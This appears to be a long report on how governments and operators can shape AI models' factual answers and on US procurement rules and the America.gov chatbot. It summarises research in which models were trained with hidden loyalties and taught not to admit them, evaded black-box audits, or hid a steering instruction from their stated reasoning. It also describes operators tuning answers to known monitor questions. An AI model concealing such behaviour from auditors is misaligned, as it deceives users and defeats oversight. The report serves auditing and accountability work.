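| Training text | The developer, though anyone who publishes widely can influence it | Months and often millions of dollars for a new large model | Usually broad | Phrases the model has memorized |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone with a copy they can train further | Hours to weeks, and cheap for a small change | One topic or one kind of user | Different answers, usually with no explanation |
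| System prompt | Whoever operates the service | Minutes, almost free | One question | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks the prompt |
| Source collection | Whoever sets up the search, and whoever edits the pages | Minutes, almost free | One page | Citations and archived copies |
| Output filter | The operator, or the company that hosts the model | Minutes to days | One word or topic | Sometimes an error message |
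| Choice of model | The operator or vendor | Minutes, almost free | One kind of question | Sometimes a model name, or a change in style |

### Training text

Governments influence the text used to train AI models, because developers collect much of it from the web and governments publish a great deal there. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China. An official who wants one number changed within days, however, will not try to retrain a model.

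Researchers first searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched articles the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the matching documents.

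Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

To see whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, which anyone can download, on Chinese articles. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to 144 questions in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favorable, but less so.

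The researchers then put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, expecting answers to the Chinese-language questions to draw more on Chinese training text. Nine research assistants compared unlabeled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time. In a wider comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favorably in their own countries' languages where the press was less free.

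The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the training text. But it used a small model with little Chinese in its original training, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The country comparison shows only a correlation. The researchers also measured whether answers were favorable to a government, not whether they were false, and a favorable answer can consist entirely of carefully chosen facts.

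The effect persists in newer models. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up, tested 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 828 questions about six countries, asked in both languages. Every model was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, but only because its English answers were already strongly favorable. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, also reports that newer models complete the state media phrases substantially more often.

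Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but others appear to be trying it deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text. It reports that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed mainly to get into training data rather than to reach human readers. Filtering is a sensible response, but it leaves the developer to decide which governments' statements count as propaganda.

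A US health agency could influence models in the same way without intending to. In a small additional study of countries' vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies also affect models' answers. CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism could therefore influence future models even if nobody asks a developer to include it.

### Post-training

Post-training suits a narrow change better because a developer can teach a model new behavior with a few thousand examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this to test how well auditors could detect such changes. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behavior.

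An AI agent had ten guesses to identify each model's behavior. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat access and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. A stronger agent or a team of experts might do better, but this agent knew there was something to find, which a member of the public would not know.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Outside tests rarely exposed the loyalty unless the testers knew which politician the model favored, but checks of the training data did expose it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another promising method, in which auditors train the model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled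 settings, this revealed hidden behaviors even when the auditors did not know what triggered them.

Both of the more successful methods require access that outsiders usually don't have to commercial models. The researchers altered all these models themselves, so their results show what a developer could hide but are not evidence that any developer has done so.

### Audits of Chinese models

China is the best-documented case of a government shaping what AI models answer. Its rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must file their public services with the internet regulator before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each.

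The Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the questions when asked in Chinese, while no American model refused more than 3 percent. About 22 percent of the answers from DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model, were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But two of the four Chinese models had an error rate of about 8 percent, within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

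Pan and Xu also tested explanations other than deliberate restriction. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should have done badly on all subjects, but the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. If Chinese training text explained the whole gap, asking in English should have removed most of it, but that made much less difference than the choice of model. The most likely remaining explanation is that companies restrict answers to comply with the rules. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved this, because they observed only finished models and could not see why the companies had built them that way.

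The US government ran its own test in 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

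The models repeated misleading party narratives at fairly low rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that in one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran copies of the models on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference. The slant must have come from the training text or from post-training, but the test could not show which.

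The administration had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The figures could still be right, and Pan and Xu's results are broadly consistent with them. But the evaluation counted only Chinese government narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat White House narratives.

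Researchers disagree about how much the language of a question affects a model's answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. CAISI found large differences between languages for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. The results may differ because the public chatbots had filters that CAISI's copies lacked, or because the two groups asked different questions.

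### Prompts, sources, filters and model choice

The remaining four points of change require no training. An agency could add an instruction telling the model not to give cancer estimates for solvents to its system prompt in the morning and delete it that evening. Users would notice only that the answers had changed. The AI company xAI, for example, has acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic.

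Asking a model to explain an answer may not reveal the instruction behind it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican would, and to hide that it was doing so. The instruction changed the model's answers but never appeared in the reasoning it gave for them. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the questions were about opinions, so the test shows only that a model's explanation can leave out an instruction that changed its answers.

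Many government models also search a collection of sources before they answer. Someone could remove the toxicologist's report from the collection, and the model might then rely on a study paid for by the solvent's manufacturer. Someone could also edit a page in the collection, as Kennedy's appointees did with CDC's page on autism. Such changes are easier to trace than the others, because users can check any sources the model cites and may find earlier versions in an archive.

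Search can also bring in other governments' claims. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and tests how searching them affects models' answers. Articles aimed at foreign audiences were especially likely to make a model's answers differ more between languages.

An output filter is separate software that blocks a question or an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, when asked to comment on 646 sensitive subjects, sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which is a clear sign of a filter. If the operator replaced the message with a polite apology, users could not easily distinguish it from a refusal by the model itself.

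Finally, a service may use several models and send each question to one of them, perhaps a cheap model for easy questions and a better one for hard ones. Two people who ask the same thing at the same moment may then get answers from different models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users of America.gov, the federal government's AI question service, got answers about the 2020 election and others got refusals. These mixed replies could come from several models, a changed prompt or ordinary randomness.

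### How to monitor a model from outside

Outsiders can rarely see these changes being made, but they can keep asking the same questions and compare the answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this automatically. Every two weeks it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records which pages they refuse.

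Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. The company's newer GPT-5 and its separate filter showed no rise, so the cause was probably specific to GPT-4.1. On September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, though the increase came from only two pages. OpenAI had not announced either change.

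Because models answer with some randomness, Dai and colleagues ran several pages another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 openly refused the page on abortion 88 times and avoided the request in other ways the remaining 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal. At that rate, a single check would miss the refusal about one time in four.

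After these repeated runs, the researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they could "only speculate" about why. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills that week. GPT-5's explanation was that the pages contained detailed medical instructions or dosages, and that explanation would also fit an ordinary safety update.

AI Watchman records whether a model will repeat a text, so anyone monitoring factual answers would have to adapt its method. A monitor for the solvent question would need at least four things.

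A monitor could repeatedly ask the model a fixed set of questions and check its answers against documents. For example, it might ask how many extra cancers the agency estimates among every 100,000 exposed workers, and compare the answer with an archived copy of the report that gives the figure as 30. The monitor needs an archived copy because the agency can change the live web page along with the model. The questions must also stay the same so that results can be compared over time. When CAISI expanded its question set between the DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations, it warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

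Scoring should cover errors and omissions as well as refusals. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested models from ten companies with links to China, and its *Guided Intelligence* describes subtle guidance in answers on subjects such as religion and culture. A monitor that counted only refusals would record those answers as normal.

**Paired wordings.** The monitor asks two questions that differ in one detail. For example, one could be about a politically disputed solvent and the other about a solvent that nobody in politics cares about. If the model starts refusing both, a general safety update is the more likely cause. If it starts refusing only the question about the disputed solvent, someone may have targeted that subject.

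The comparison question has to be chosen carefully, because restrictions can spread to other subjects. CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* that Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, even when the question was about another country. A monitor that used questions about other countries as its neutral comparison would have underestimated the slant.

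Information about the person asking can affect a model's answers just as much. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to political questionnaires, changing only how the asker described themselves. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Factual answers may shift less than opinions, but a monitor should still keep the asker's description constant, or vary it deliberately and report the results for each description separately.

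Each question needs to be asked dozens of times per round, each time in a fresh conversation. Asking many different questions once each is not a substitute, because questions on the same subject often succeed or fail together.

The monitor should save the exact question, the full answer, any citations, the time and whatever model name the service displays. Comparing these records over time can show which release changed. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) used data from SpeechMap.ai, a nonprofit that tracks what models will discuss, to show that DeepSeek's May 2025 release was the company's most strictly controlled up to then. CAISI also ranked that release as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

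An operator who knows a monitor's test questions could correct the model's answers to those questions and leave other answers distorted. The monitor should therefore keep some questions private, even though outsiders cannot check those questions until the monitor releases them.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor asks an agency's service the solvent question 50 times and gets 2 refusals. A month later it asks another 50 times and gets 20. To test whether chance could explain the rise, assume that the true refusal rate never changed. The best estimate of that rate is then 22 refusals in 100 answers, or 0.22. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two rounds would typically be by chance, is

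√(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 percentage points. The refusal rate actually rose from 4 to 40 percent, a difference of 36 points. Dividing 0.36 by 0.083 gives a z score of about 4.3, which means that the difference is more than four times what chance would typically produce. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation.

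The monitor's count could rise from 2 refusals in 50 to 20 in 50 without anyone writing a new instruction or altering a model, if the service uses two models and changes the share of traffic each one handles. Suppose model A never refuses the question and model B refuses it 80 percent of the time. In the first month, B handles 5 percent of the traffic, so the overall refusal rate is 0.05 × 80 percent, or 4 percent, which is 2 in 50. In the second month, B handles half of the traffic, so the rate is 0.5 × 80 percent, or 40 percent, which is 20 in 50.

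To save money, a service may also store an answer and give it to the next person who asks the same question. The calculation above assumes 50 independent answers in each round, but the second round might contain only five, each delivered ten times. The 20 refusals would then be just two separate refusals out of five answers. If the true refusal rate were still 4 percent, two or more refusals in five would occur about 1.5 percent of the time, so a monitor that tracked 100 questions would expect to see this once or twice in every round without any real change.

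A monitor can look for stored replies by checking whether answers match word for word, and can make them less likely by slightly varying how it phrases its questions. It can also look for signs of two models, such as distinct writing styles. It is much less likely to learn why the agency switched models. The agency may have switched to model B because it was cheaper, because model A had broken down, or because an appointee disliked the number 30, and the answers would look the same in all three cases.

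Outsiders can judge whether a model's new answer has any scientific support if the correct answer is documented, but the model's replies contain little evidence of a political motive. To establish a motive, an investigator would need the old prompts, the records of which model answered, and the messages of whoever ordered the change. The agency and its vendors hold all of these and can delete them.

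## What does the US government demand of the AI models it buys?

An agency that suspects a vendor of slanting a model has an advantage over outside monitors, because it can require some of the vendor's records as a condition of purchase. Since December 2025, US agencies have had to request information about every LLM they buy. The rules cover much of what a vendor can do to a model's factual answers, but little of what the agency can do to them afterward.

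### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
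- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Because of that exception, the second principle is partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can meet it by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt or test results. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

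The order gives three examples as justification. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third produced the answer that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is clearly a factual error, and the first two involve images, although the order covers language models. The first problem did occur, and Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024 after users posted such pictures.

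The order can be justified without these examples. The government, like any customer, may insist on an accurate product, and people who need an answer from a government service can't switch to a competitor. A hidden slant in a model that many agencies use would do harm whichever party it favored. The order also leaves the private market alone, at least on paper, stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models function.

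The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend as a standard of accuracy. It covers the suppression of facts about race or sex, which any rule on truthfulness should forbid, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some questions about those concepts are factual. For example, researchers have measured hiring discrimination by sending employers matching résumés under different names. A model that reported their results accurately would satisfy the first principle, but an official could object to the same answer under the second, and the order does not settle which principle prevails.

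### What agencies must ask vendors

The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. The memo's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The memo applies to any LLM an agency procures, for any use, including LLMs inside other software. It exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. It also exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source license, but should check those models against the principles before use.

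Every vendor must supply four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often describes training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, and the memo suggests that models serving the public might. The agency can ask about anything done in training that affects factual accuracy, the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask for system prompts, particularly instructions on what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and can ask a reseller to disclose any prompts or filters of its own. These are sensible questions, and they cover most of the points at which a vendor could change a model's answer. But they are optional,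 and the memo doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors tell them.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and add a process for their own users to report answers that violate the principles. The memo does not specify who must read the reports, how quickly, or what happens if the agency caused the bad answer. A member of the public who gets a wrong figure from an agency's chatbot is not an agency user, and may be able to report it only through the vendor's feedback channel.

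Agencies should also state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that a vendor cannot dismiss a breach as a technicality. This supports ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem, and it may matter to whistleblowers who accuse a vendor of billing for a noncompliant model. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise, while the executive order has no expiry date.

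### How the Energy Department applied it

On May 8, 2026, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter with a clause to insert into contracts. The clause's truth-seeking requirements mainly concern the contractor's methods. The contractor warrants that it used reasonable processes to promote factual answers, such as curated sources and benchmark tests, and must document the subjects on which the model is less reliable. If the department reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at no extra cost. A company can keep such a promise even though no developer can guarantee that an LLM will always be right.

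The neutrality rule is less carefully worded. By default, a model's answers may not promote or disadvantage any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint". "Viewpoint" is much broader than "ideological dogma". The belief that natural cycles explain recent warming is a viewpoint, and a model that correctly rejects it disadvantages it. A reasonable contracting officer would give the accuracy rule priority. But the department published the 2025 climate report by five dissenting authors, so its officers may not all agree on which answers are neutral.

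Contractors must test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and must check every year that the system still complies. They must give written notice before making any material change to training data, safety policies or filters that is likely to affect accuracy, although the clause does not specify how many days in advance. If a contractor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the service, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or terminate the contract.

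The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department explained that applying the policy to research was complex and promised further guidance. Much of the department's science is therefore exempt from the rules for now.

### GSA's clause, in three versions

GSA buys centrally for many agencies, so it has more influence than any single department. It released a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026 and a second in June, with comments open until August 3. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency then issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its standard terms that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it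 became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | The model "must be truthful" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy |
| Neutrality | No favoring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favoring "ideological dogmas" | No separate rule, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
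| Notice of a change that makes answers less truthful or more biased | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | No cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer chooses | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

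The March draft barred a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, which could have made interference easier. If an agency had told a model to give the public a false cancer estimate, the vendor might not have been allowed to let the model refuse, even if the vendor had a policy against fabricated health statistics. GSA removed the rule in June, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

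The same draft also required a system to give the agency a summary of the steps, the reason for choosing a model, and links to the sources when it searched documents or chose among several models. These records could have helped expose interference, because agency staff could have used them to work out why an answer changed from 30 to 3 much more easily than an outsider could.

The June draft went furthest on neutrality. It prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through training data, further training, system prompts or the sources a model searches, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also required vendors to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, or before modifying one to comply with another government's rules.

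Companies objected that they couldn't promise all this. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, argued that factual errors are inherent in current LLMs, so a strict "must be truthful" rule would punish vendors for a limitation of the technology. It also pointed out that resellers often learn that a model has changed only when its developer publishes release notes. It called "neutral, nonpartisan" a subjective standard that different contracting officers would enforce differently.

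Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 75 commenters responded to the clause. Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, wanted GSA to withdraw it. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards", and wanted the clause to recognize that developers and government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves.

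These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but their complaint about resellers is sound, because resellers can't honestly certify training they know little about. The June draft had already made enforcement fairer by requiring the government to give specific written notice before liability and to explain its reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

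The clause in force no longer lists the "Unbiased AI Principles" and mostly drops the phrase, but vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal. However, an executive order, which GSA cannot repeal, still requires agencies to write compliance with both principles into their contracts. A company selling to the Energy Department may therefore face a neutrality rule that is not in GSA's clause.

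When GSA softened the clause, it also dropped the explicit ban on embedding partisan judgments through prompts and sources. A vendor that embeds such judgments could still violate the duty to prioritize accuracy if they make answers false, but the vendor would be harder to hold responsible for answers that are accurate but selective.

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause now covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data passes through it. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

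### What the agency tells the model

Suppose an agency buys a model that correctly gives the solvent estimate as 30. The vendor has disclosed its training methods and system prompt, and the model has passed every test. A month later, an appointee has the agency's staff add an instruction telling the model to give 3 instead.

The executive order does not clearly prohibit this. It limits which models an agency may buy, and the agency has bought a truthful one. The order's ban on encoding ideological judgments applies to developers. Its general policy of promoting "trustworthy AI" arguably covers the agency's conduct too, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

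Under M-26-04, agencies may ask whether a vendor offers "customizable system instructions" that they can add to those already in the model. The memo does not restrict what an agency may write in these instructions or require it to keep a copy. The memo's most relevant rules apply when an agency builds a model itself. The agency must then consider applying the principles, and its documentation should cover training, testing, user feedback and how staff can configure the model's controls. The memo does not require the agency to publish this documentation or to record who ordered an instruction.

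An earlier memo on how agencies use AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. As the Energy Department restates the definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as rights, health or safety. A model that helps decide benefit claims would normally qualify. A chatbot that answers questions about solvents might not, because the worker who reads the answer makes the decision. If it did qualify, testing could catch the wrong number, but the agency would be checking its own work. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, which could show that the chatbot exists but not what its instructions are.

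GSA's drafts would have made an agency's instructions harder to see. Both classified the government's system prompts as government data, which the government owns and the vendor may use only for permitted purposes. The March draft also required vendors to treat a system customized for the government as confidential. This is reasonable, since prompts can contain personal or security information, but an engineer at the vendor who found the instruction to answer 3 would have had no right under the clause to publish it.

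The government's tests might find the error. The March draft allowed the government to test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would include the agency's added instructions. But the government owned the tests and did not have to disclose the underlying data or methods. It could give the results to the vendor so that the vendor could fix the problem, but the draft did not provide for releasing them to the public. An agency could even blame the vendor for an answer that the agency's own instruction had caused. BSA's request for shared responsibility would have helped with that, at least on liability.

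The Energy Department's letter also has no rule on who may change the department's own instructions to an AI system after the system has passed its checks. The department may not "deploy" a system without documented compliance, and it must validate accuracy before operation. But the clause makes the contractor, not the department, responsible for truthfulness and neutrality.

### Will vendors try to please officials?

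Critics worry that vague rules will lead companies to guess what officials want. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should evaluate models for bias. But she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could justify not working with a company by labeling content ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the clause still left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, though less than the drafts had.

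This objection is plausible because a vendor has more to lose by fighting the agency than by avoiding the subject. If a model contradicts an agency head about the solvent, the truth-seeking principle supports the vendor's position. But the agency decides whether the model is truthful, may use tests the vendor has not seen, and can suspend the service at any time. The vendor could fight and perhaps win, but it would lose little by making the model decline questions about solvents, and nobody would have to order it to do so.

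There is little evidence that this is happening. None of the critics quoted here identified a model whose factual answers had changed because of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in the autumn of 2025, a few months after Trump signed it. The companies may have been responding to the order, to customers or to older criticism, and the tests measured even-handedness on disputed topics more than factual accuracy.

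The government has shown that it will drop a supplier over a disagreement. In early 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute reportedly began when the Defense Department demanded that the company allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". Although the dispute was about how the military could use the model, not what the model stated as fact, other vendors could conclude that they might lose government business if they disagree with the government.

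However, large vendors evidently have some bargaining power. After companies openly criticized the drafts of GSA's clause, GSA replaced absolute duties with duties to make reasonable efforts and capped the companies' liability. The companies used their power mainly to reduce their own legal risk, so their success does not show that they would defend an accurate answer that an official disliked.

A clearer standard would reduce the problem. An agency could test the model with the kind of documented questions an outside monitor would ask, and hold the vendor to an agreed error rate. The vendor would then know that answering "30" was safe because the published assessment supported it, although this would help only as long as nobody rewrote the assessment.

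### Pressure without a contract

On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI. Companies that follow the guide would then have one less reminder to check for false claims, though the deletion itself wouldn't change any model's answers. The framework also applies to vendors through contracts, since the Energy Department's letter requires AI systems to follow the framework's guidance.

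On December 11, 2025, the same day as M-26-04, Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter their "truthful outputs". It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump argued the law might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

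A state that ordered a chatbot to misstate a cancer estimate would deserve this treatment, but Colorado's law mainly concerns decisions about people, where it is often unclear what a truthful output would be. A score predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan is an estimate, and changing how a model calculates it may make it more or less accurate. An FTC policy statement also cannot cancel a state law by itself, because courts decide whether federal law overrides it. The order has no equivalent instruction to look for federal agencies that alter a model's truthful outputs.

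State officials can apply pressure too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some chatbots had put Trump last. Bailey called these answers misleading, suggested they might violate the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies had designed their chatbots.

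Bailey cited facts in Trump's favor, including the move of the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Denying the move would be a factual error, but a ranking of presidents depends on how much weight each fact gets, so evidence alone can't settle it. Declining to rank them would have been a reasonable answer. Whatever the constitutional limits on such demands, a company has to pay lawyers to respond, and it can avoid another letter by limiting its chatbot's answers about the president.

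## What happened when America.gov contradicted the president?

The purchasing rules put few limits on what an agency tells a model after buying it. On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to answer the public's questions. Within hours, the site began refusing to answer questions on which it had contradicted the president. Reporters documented the change but could not establish its cause.

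### The service

America.gov opens with a chat box and requires no account. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that GSA operates the site, so the agency that wrote the AI clause for vendors is also the deploying agency. The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built it. Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who led the project, told reporters that the site runs on Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The site does not prominently identify its models.

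Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that the service draws on more than 29,000 official sources. The government promises on the site that every answer comes from official government websites, with links, and that the accuracy of the answers is "never influenced by third parties". This promise does not cover influence by the government itself, which writes both the pages and the chatbot's instructions.

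Some restrictions are public. The site does not offer "campaign or party information", and it declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. It may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours. But GSA has not published the system prompt, and when Lotz asked the chatbot about its guardrails, it said it could not share internal instructions.

### September 29

Trump unveiled the site in Washington on Tuesday morning. Associated Press (AP) reporters tried it during the event, and their story appeared as ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tested some of Trump's economic claims the same morning. The answers contradicted the president on many subjects:

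| Subject | Trump's position | America.gov's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 election | Fraud cost him the election | Official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome |
| Third term | He has often suggested he wants one | The Constitution bars anyone from being elected more than twice, and he already has been |
| Climate change | A "hoax" | Recent warming is largely due to human emissions |
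| Grocery prices | They have "come way down" | They have not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| Presidential salary | He was the first to give it up | Washington, Hoover and Kennedy declined theirs before him |

The answer on a third term ended with a note that it was not legal advice. The service therefore probably had an instruction about legal advice from the start, and it followed that instruction without withholding the fact.

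The refusals began while Trump was still speaking. When AP asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, although both are matters of public record. AP's story was online by noon, so the change came very soon after the site went public.

That afternoon the chatbot also refused Legum's question about grocery prices. By the evening it was answering such questions again.

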